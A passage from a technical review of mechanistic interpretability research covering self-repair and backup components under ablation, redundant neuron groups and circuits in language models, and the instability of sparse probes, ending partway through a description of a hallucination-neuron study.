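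McGrath and colleagues also found a second response, which needs no backup. Late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, a behaviour they call erasure. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 70% of that amount. The net contribution is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.9 instead of 3. Nothing has taken over the attention layer's work, even though it looks as if another component has made up the missing 2.1.

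In the middle layers, backups and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda attribute to backups seems to include reduced erasure. Compensation tracked damage most closely for layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. At that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less.

### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

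McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only prompts about facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on. Their models included GPT-2, several sizes of Pythia and Llama-7B. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

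Many heads in the later layers had positive self-repair on average, but the repair was partial and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

One of the causes they identified involves no component that responds to the missing head. Before converting the stream into logits, the model divides it by a factor S that is proportional to its length. A useful head often writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it usually makes the stream shorter and changes the factor to a smaller value S′. If the head is in the last layer, so that no head or MLP block can respond, the logit changes by

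Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In a hypothetical example, a token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and removing the head shrinks the factor by 2%, so S/S′ is about 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the expected drop of 0.5 seems to have disappeared, but only because the model slightly amplified everything else.

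Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. To get a usable average, they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%, and setting negative values to zero makes random noise look like repair. Later experiments suggest that normalization plays a smaller role in some settings. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization statistics fixed in GPT-2 small, the known backups still became more important after the name movers were removed, and the increase was only about a fifth smaller. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization.

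Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual MLP neurons. They removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most for the loss. The neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative. In Llama-7B, the top neuron alone often restored a tenth of the missing head's effect. But these neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher who identifies the repairing neurons on one set of prompts may therefore find that few of them contribute to the repair on the next, much as Li and Subramani found for neurons with high attribution scores.

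### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which most apparent repair is opposition that existed before the component was removed. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then changed these core neurons gradually and measured how other units, including MLP neurons and directions in the output of attention heads, contributed to the verdict.

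They express the change as a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation it takes on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. The contribution E of another unit turned out to follow a nearly straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the unit depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its γ is negative, which means its contribution rises as the core's signal fades. Of 81 units, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a reliably positive γ. Lines fitted to the doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted contributions at the half-doses fairly well.

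A backup that switched on only when the core failed would produce a flat line and then a sudden rise. The results are evidence against that kind of backup, but they don't rule out others. In the worked example, h₂ = 3 − h₁ between 0 and 3, so the backup's response is also a straight line. A negative γ means that a unit contributes more as the core weakens, whether or not it originally opposed the core.

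Distinguishing the two requires looking at the intact model, where many of the counterweights opposed the correct verdict, as the theory predicts. The known backups in GPT-2, however, as a group made a small positive contribution to the correct name before anyone removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues count seven heads in that circuit as counterweights because the heads' contributions follow such a line with a negative slope, but the slope alone can't show that a head opposed the correct name in the intact model. The researchers' other evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

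### Conditional Co-Ablation

Finding a backup requires removing whatever it backs up. Gong and colleagues turned this into a method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks all other heads by how much more important they become without it:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts (96 in the main experiment) and record the logits for the next token.
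2. Remove each candidate head by itself, setting its output to zero, and record how the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate again and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Convert both changes into sizes and subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4.

The size of a change v is

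size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is equal for all tokens, since it would leave the probabilities unchanged. The method doesn't need to know the correct answer.

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, while a dormant backup scores high. In the worked example, removing h₂ changes the output by 0 while h₁ is present and by 3 after h₁ is removed. The two copies would give the same result, so a high score doesn't show whether a unit was dormant or already active.

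Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible without this comparison. Their construction resembles

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 afterwards, and b is a unit with activation 1. While q is 1, b has no effect on the output and its gradient is 0. An irrelevant unit with activation 1 has exactly the same record. No score that uses only a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can tell the two apart.

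The main test was whether CoAx could pick out the eight known backups from the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup from this group, where 0.5 is chance.

| How each head is scored | Intact model | After removing the name movers | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
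| Activation × gradient | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Activation × gradient with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

A version of integrated gradients reached only 0.581 in the intact model. GradDrop is a correction that recalculates the gradient while blocking it at one layer at a time. In the worked example, blocking the route through h₂ leaves a gradient of 1, which gives h₁ its proper score of 3. GradDrop can't correct the score for h₂, whose activation is 0. The table shows that all three methods do well in the last column, so comparing the two conditions matters far more than the choice of score.

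CoAx also depended on the right primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. CoAx's score fell to about 0.40 with these groups as the primary set.

Only four of the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest were known backups, although the others may be undocumented backups. The test is also partly circular, because researchers originally identified the known backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five dormant heads from attention patterns and direct effects in the intact model. On that list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

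However, real backups do leave traces in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers gave 0.93 on the original list, without any ablation. The proof doesn't rule this out because it only covers scores computed from each unit separately.

To check that the top eight heads contributed to the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. But it fell by 1.36 when they froze the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest in the intact model, though none of those was a known backup. A large drop in this test therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads.

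The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve combinations of primary sets and prompt formats in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's CoAx score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12. CoAx also had no clear advantage over existing methods in eight other models of up to 8 billion parameters. In these models, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help the model continue repeated sequences, along with ten more that each method selected. The CoAx selection did on average 6.7 times as much damage as random heads, compared with 6.9 times for GradDrop and 6.6 for plain activation times gradient, neither of which uses information from the model after the first removal.

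### The cost of testing groups

In principle, one could find every backup by testing groups of components instead of single ones. This is feasible for pairs in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it quickly becomes impossible for larger groups. The name movers and backups together total eleven heads, and there are roughly 10 quadrillion possible groups of that size.

CoAx avoids this by testing each candidate against the primary set as a whole. With 141 candidates, it needs 283 passes over the prompts beyond the first, intact run. Testing every candidate with each name mover separately takes 567 passes, and gave a slightly lower score of 0.927 because it misses effects that depend on three or more heads. These effects can be all there is. If a third copy joins the first worked example,

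output = min(3, h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

with all three activations at 3, removing any two of them changes nothing. Tests of every single neuron and every pair would find no effect. CoAx would also miss h₂ if the researcher supplied only h₁ as the primary set, because h₃ would still be enough to keep the output at 3. The GPT-2 circuit is more forgiving, and a single name mover was enough for a score of 0.94. But researchers already knew which heads to remove there, and CoAx has no way to find a primary set by itself.

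Searching for backup neurons takes much longer than searching for backup heads because a model has many more neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gong and colleagues took about three minutes to remove all 1,024 heads, one at a time, on 48 prompts. At that speed, a CoAx scan of the model's 459,000 MLP neurons would take about 45 hours on one GPU, and testing every pair would take nearly 600 years. Gong and colleagues have tried CoAx on MLP neurons only in GPT-2 small, where they divided the neurons into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. It is therefore unknown whether CoAx can identify single backup neurons.

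### Whether ablation creates the repair

Rushing and Nanda raise the more basic objection that ablation can create combinations of activations that could not otherwise occur. The model was never trained to handle these, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. The normalization effect is a clear example, since it results simply from dividing by a smaller number. They suspect that other cases of self-repair are similar side effects.

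Setting a neuron's activation to zero can distort its signal instead of removing it. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 3, would carry no information about whether the statement is true. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, zeroing the activation on the true statement pushes it well past the value for "false" (λ = −3), and zeroing it on the false statement triples the signal for "false" (λ = 3).

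Several results suggest that repair doesn't occur only under extreme interventions. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros, averages, values from other prompts or random values, and CoAx found the GPT-2 backups about equally well in each case. When they weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. Ahmad and colleagues found their straight lines while keeping each core neuron between two values it takes on real statements. Even so, a value that is normal for a neuron by itself can be abnormal in combination with the model's other activations, for instance when the core neuron indicates "false" and everything before it indicates "true".

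The objection also doesn't explain why a model would have backups for failures that never happen in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda instead propose the iterative inference hypothesis, that many heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal in the stream that the task is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. In support, they note that the backup name movers also copy names in other text, where they aren't replacing another head. The backups also began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. But heads that continue repeated sequences didn't seem to have substitutes, so the hypothesis may cover only some tasks.

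If the hypothesis is right, the backup heads respond to an ablation as they would to any unfinished task, rather than serving as spares, even though the ablation puts the model in an unusual state. One could test this without ablating anything by finding ordinary sentences on which the name movers are weak and checking whether the backups contribute more there. Even if all self-repair were an artefact, it would still distort ablation experiments.

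## How several groups of neurons can each be enough

Unlike the backup heads in GPT-2, alternative sufficient sets could all operate in the intact model, each able to produce the behaviour by itself. As of 2024, Mueller knew of none in a large language model. Several studies have since reported groups that seem to qualify, but their tests are not equivalent. In some, a group has to preserve the answer after the researchers remove other neurons, while in others it has to change the answer.

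### Knowledge neurons

The idea that separate neurons can hold the same information comes from work on how models recall facts. In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores each fact in a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), and used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the right answer on fill-in-the-blank prompts about it. When they set the top-scoring neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell, while other answers stayed much the same.

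The number of neurons found depends partly on the search method. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept neurons that reached 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold until between two and five neurons remained. This rule selects only a handful of neurons even if the model uses hundreds.

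Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, claimed that different sets of neurons can store the same fact. In their illustration, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect on the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all five makes it collapse. They called such sets degenerate, after the biological term, because each set may also help with other facts and so can't simply be deleted.

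Testing every combination would have taken too long, so their search covered only pairs. It looked for two neurons that each lower the probability by no more than a small threshold when removed alone, and by more than a larger threshold when removed together. Two copies would pass this test, and so would some pairs that aren't redundant at all, because probabilities level off near 100%. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one has probability

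p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m is its margin, the right answer's logit minus the other's. Two neurons each add 3 to the margin, for a total of 6. With both in place, p is 99.8%. Removing one lowers it to 95.3%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. The first removal costs about 4 points and the second about 45, although each neuron adds exactly 3 whether or not the other is present.

Niu and colleagues doubted that such neurons store facts. They applied the same search to grammar in BERT and found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer the model preferred. They also tested ROME, a related method that changes a fact by editing MLP weights. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome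 as its capital. ROME failed this test and a similar one with synonyms.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns for producing particular tokens that don't amount to knowledge. On that view, two degenerate sets for the capital of Tanzania might be two ways of producing "Dodoma" after a certain wording. The sets would still be redundant, but the model wouldn't necessarily have two copies of the fact.

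### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

The six "an" neurons are one of thousands of groups that Shilov and colleagues found in the same model, which they call neuron communities. The search doesn't start from a chosen task:

1. Score the MLP neurons at the last token of each of ten million prompts, using activation times gradient, and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
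3. Use an algorithm to divide the network of links into tightly connected groups. Repeat this at six levels of coarseness and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on new prompts.

Shilov and colleagues test each group with the three ablations already described for the "an" neurons, again within layers that contain members of the group, and set a KL divergence threshold for each ablation. They exclude 17 "always on" neurons, which rank highly on more than a fifth of all prompts, from the communities and never remove them in the second and third tests.

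| Test | Neurons set to zero | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in the same layers | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in the same layers, including the community | At least 0.7 |

Some community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. On prompts where no community passed, the model may depend on many neurons at once, or on small groups that the search missed.

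Some of this coverage may be due to chance, since each prompt can have many candidate communities and layer combinations. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, and the shuffled groups still covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The behaviours are also mostly simple. A language model classified 42% of the communities from one level of coarseness as completing common phrases such as "each other", and fewer than 4% as doing retrieval or computation.

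To find out how the six "an" neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts on which the full group had passed. They zeroed the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers, again leaving the always-on ones unchanged. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

| "An" neurons kept | Mean divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
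| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but it isn't necessary as long as others remain. Any five of the six neurons are enough, so none of them belongs to every sufficient set. Other MLP neurons in these layers can't be compensating for the missing one, because they were already off.

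This is good evidence that, within the six layers, different sets of neurons can each be enough, although these sets overlap. The pair in layers 5 and 14 is enough, but the other four neurons give a divergence of 0.65, above the 0.2 threshold, so they can't replace the pair. Some of the tolerance may also come from saturation, as in the two-answer example. If every neuron raises the scores of words that begin with a vowel, the last few increases hardly change the probabilities.

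Other communities are more sensitive to losing neurons. In a community of seven neurons that helps copy names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Twelve neurons and the Lion King

Many interpretability demonstrations change a model's answer by using a group of its neurons. Yavuz (2026) discusses one from the company Goodfire in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the main character's father. When 18 neurons were removed, it answered "Simba", the main character, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

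The comparison with random neurons shows that the chosen 18 matter more than most, but not whether all 18 are needed or whether a different group would do. Yavuz, working alone, studied both issues in three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step is to identify Simba, and the second is to identify Scar. Each model answered 10 or 11 of 20 such questions well enough to include.

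For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and used activation patching to replace their values at the last token with the values they take when the model is given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer flips if the first token of "Simba" becomes more probable than that of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

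| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips a question | Flipped questions with separate subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits only, without checking what the models would write after patching each one.

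In the last column, overwriting either group is enough to put "Simba" ahead, so the original answer, "Scar", depends on both groups keeping their values. If either group could produce "Scar" on its own, overwriting the other would leave "Scar" ahead.

Separate groups of neurons may not need to have the same function for each group to be enough to flip the model's answer. Suppose that patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin between two answers by 0.7, and that these effects add. If the margin is 2, any three neurons flip the answer, so the 12 neurons contain four separate groups that are each enough. If the margin is 6, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Whether the same 12 neurons contain separate sufficient groups therefore depends on how confident the model was.

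The results fit this account fairly well. Among questions that the full group could flip, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the questions differ in more than their margins. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets well, but the real effects were on average about a fifth smaller, so what the neurons do may overlap somewhat.

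### Controls for content

Another experiment by Yavuz shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them to zero lowered the margin of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

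Yavuz then replaced each neuron's value with its value on a different capital question, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relies on, but there was no evidence that this signal was related to Paris or Stockholm.

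Yavuz calls this a content-matched control. It tests whether the neurons' values on this particular input matter, whereas a random-neuron control tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others. A group that supports every answer equally passes the random-neuron control but fails the content-matched one.

The experiment also shows how much the definition of "enough" matters. Yavuz counted a subset as enough if it produced at least half of the group's full effect, and found separate subsets for 8 of the 10 questions. But the effects of these neurons add up almost perfectly. If such a group can be split into two halves with equal effect, each half counts as enough, even if no neuron can replace another.

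In the Lion King experiment, values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model. Values from the matching first step lowered it by 152% to 189%. A drop of more than 100% flips the answer. Roughly half of the effect therefore came from disturbing the neurons and didn't require information about Simba.

Shilov and colleagues also used zeros in their tests, so some communities might supply only a steady signal. This is unlikely for the "an" group, which passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of them ending in the article "an".

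### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about alternative sufficient sets, though it concerns connections between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than neurons. They argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a model can have many circuits for one task with almost nothing in common. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 small and the task in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. A circuit has to work with every other connection set to zero. An answer counts as correct if the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%.

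The search gives each connection e an adjustable number, which determines a probability pₑ of keeping it. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights alone. After finding a first circuit R, the researchers search again with an extra penalty:

loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

overlap = (sum of pₑ over the connections in R) / (number of connections in the model)

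The fidelity term penalizes wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalizes keeping many connections. The completeness term favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. The overlap term penalizes reusing connections from R. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each penalty counts.

The paper's two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 96 / 2,351 = 4.1%. That is about twice the 46 or so connections that two random circuits of the same sizes would share, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and mostly scored above 95%. After 20 searches on the name task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

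The researchers also compared the heads and MLP blocks at either end of the connections and found much more overlap, so low overlap in connections doesn't mean that the circuits use different components. As with the copying circuits in Pythia, the connections don't show which neurons within an MLP block matter.

### A counting argument and its assumptions

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical explanation based on the enormous number of possible circuits. It treats the effect of keeping a connection as a list of numbers, one for each output score on each prompt. A circuit's effect is the sum of the lists for its connections. The proof divides the space of possible sums into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell, so their effects differ by at most δ on every score. A further count shows that with enough circuits per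 cell, two in the same cell will also share few connections.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

- Removing a connection simply subtracts a term from the residual stream, and the model has no normalization.
- The effects of connections on the output add up, apart from a small error.
- The intact model prefers its answer by a margin of at least γ, and a circuit's scores differ from the intact model's by less than γ/2.

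The proof needs the last assumption, that both circuits' scores are close to those of the intact model, to conclude that both circuits succeed at the task. The counting shows only that the two circuits resemble each other, and two circuits that both fail could also share a cell.

The guarantee also depends on the number of prompts, because each additional score multiplies the number of cells. The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP block, which makes 12 × 13 = 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. With ten cells per score, 46 prompts with one score each already give 10⁴⁶ cells, and the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments divide the model more finely, into about 32,500 connections, for which the argument would extend to more prompts. Even so, the argument makes non-uniqueness plausible but does not prove that GPT-2 has two working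 circuits for the name task.

### Whether the search creates what it finds

Training a mask (the choice of which connections to keep) might assemble a mechanism that the intact model never uses. Choosing 1,158 connections from 32,500 takes about 7,200 bits, while the 13 trained numbers that improved Qwen's maths take up at most 416 bits at 32-bit precision. A mask can therefore hold enough information to teach the network something new without changing any of its weights.

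The paper's own ablations give some support to this objection. When the researchers removed only the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were a working alternative inside the intact model, one might expect it to keep accuracy up. There are other possible explanations, however. The 96 shared connections may be vital to both circuits, and the completeness term in the search favours circuits whose removal does this kind of damage. A better test would remove only the connections that the first circuit does not share with the second.

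The smallest circuit in the paper is also suspicious. Its three connections lead from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head and on to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But it keeps only the head's value input, which determines what the head copies, and cuts the inputs that determine which positions it attends to. Without those, the head has to weight all earlier positions equally, so a name that appears twice counts double. If the head lowers the probability of names it attends to, as negative name movers do, it would penalize "John" twice and "Mary" once, and the circuit would choose "Mary". That would differ from the method of the intact model, whose name movers attend to the right name and copy it.

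Stricter requirements also make the circuits more alike. The researchers repeated the search with Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when each circuit only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the intact model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that the second requirement preserves connections unrelated to the task, although that requirement seems the better guide to how the intact model works, because the model produces those probabilities too.

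The objection can't explain all the variety, since some methods, such as ACDC, don't train a mask. The researchers varied the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads. When it replaced connections with values from altered prompts, 174 connections survived in every run, about half of the average circuit, and the rest depended on the arbitrary choice of order. This is evidence that one search can't identify the only circuit for a task, but these circuits overlap far more than circuits that share only 4% of their connections.

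He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found even less variety by testing sets of attention heads directly. They used five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differ only in random seed. For each set, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a second prompt and checked whether the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the original GPT-2 small, no pair did, and the smallest successful set had three heads.

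That result doesn't rule out larger sets that succeed without the pair that passed. As in Yavuz's experiment, the heads had to change an answer with the rest of the model running, which is in some ways easier than producing an answer alone. Still, if the name task had many equally good small circuits, more than one pair would probably have passed.

A useful control for trained masks would be to search for a circuit that gives the wrong answer, for example one that always names the person who appears twice. If the search finds such circuits as easily as correct ones, a high score is weak evidence of what the intact model does.

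### When two explanations count as the same

Checking every candidate explanation can also show that a network has several, without trained masks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this with networks small enough to search completely. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which take true or false inputs and give a true or false output. They asked whether the usual criteria of interpretability research make an explanation identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets those criteria.

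"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports that more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a unique explanation either, because several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

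Two algorithms can always give the same output but use different intermediate steps. For example, one way to compute "exactly one of a and b is true" is to work out "a or b" and "both a and b", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "a without b" and "b without a", then check whether either is true. Researchers would look for different neurons depending on which algorithm they accepted.

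Some of this variety may be harmless, because two circuits could use different connections to carry out the same algorithm. A researcher who finds either one would then understand the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test for this without first describing the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

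Nobody can list all such networks, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit. They then measure how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into another's. If two models use the same algorithm, a model should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model. Their score is 1 if these two distances are indistinguishable and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants.

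They first tried this method on small transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the models' algorithms sort the list, and two count its entries. Models with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so the method can detect partial similarity as well as a match.

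Sun and Toneva then compared models on the task about John and Mary. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one circuit and Pythia models share another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. The largest model in the comparison has about 2.8 billion parameters, so applying the results to the largest commercial models is still extrapolation.

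The method compares whole models, so it doesn't yet show whether the two circuits in GPT-2 are equivalent. It also has to start from a known circuit. If a model has a second sufficient circuit, part of that circuit lies among the components that Sun and Toneva alter because they assume those components don't matter.

Running the circuits on prompts outside the original test would compare them more directly, because two circuits that carry out the same algorithm should fail on the same inputs. For example, if both names appeared twice, a circuit that only counts names could not choose between them, but one that uses word order might still produce the right answer.

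## Why probes and neuron rankings pick unstable sets

When several neurons carry the same information, a method that reports only a few of them leaves others out, and the choice may be arbitrary. The correlation clustering of BERT explicitly kept a random neuron from each group. Probes also select among such neurons, though less visibly, especially when researchers train them to use as few neurons as possible.

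### How a sparse probe chooses between copies

A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training looks for weights that predict the property well while keeping a penalty small. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the best prediction requires their weights to add up to 2. The probe predicts equally well however it divides the 2 between them, so only the penalty can favor one split over another. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

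| Weights of the two copies | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is split equally. The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the split under L1 depends on details of the software, such as the order in which it updates the weights.

Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but tiny differences between them make the L1 choice more extreme. If the second neuron's activations are 1% larger than the first's, a weight of 1.98 on the second neuron has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the first. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when all the weight is on the second neuron. Under an L2 penalty, the weights stay nearly equal, at about 0.99 and 1.00. A researcher who lists the neurons with nonzero weights would report one neuron under L1 and two under L2 from the same data.

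Sajjad and colleagues describe a compromise called the elastic net, which adds the two penalties. In the example with exact copies, the total penalty is 2 + 4 = 6 for weights of 2 and 0, and 2 + 2 = 4 for weights of 1 and 1. The elastic net therefore keeps both copies, but it can still set the weights of irrelevant neurons to zero.

Researchers can detect arbitrary choices with the bootstrap. They draw a new training set of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the originals. Then they retrain the probe and compare the two selections of neurons. If near-copies differ by only 1%, a slightly different sample can easily reverse which one looks better. For example, if the useful information is in ten pairs of near-copies and the probe picks one neuron from each pair at random, two selections would share about five neurons and include about 15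 different neurons in total. That gives a Jaccard index of 5/15 = 0.33, even though the probe's accuracy would hardly change.

A neuron with a weak but unique contribution can also drop out when the sample changes, because its benefit barely exceeds the penalty, so an unstable selection doesn't prove that there are copies.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 probe to look for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They report that fewer than one MLP neuron in a thousand is enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. They call these H-neurons. The method has three steps:

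1. Ask the model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers incorrectly without admitting ignorance.
2. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, averaged over the tokens that contain the answer and, separately, over the other tokens.
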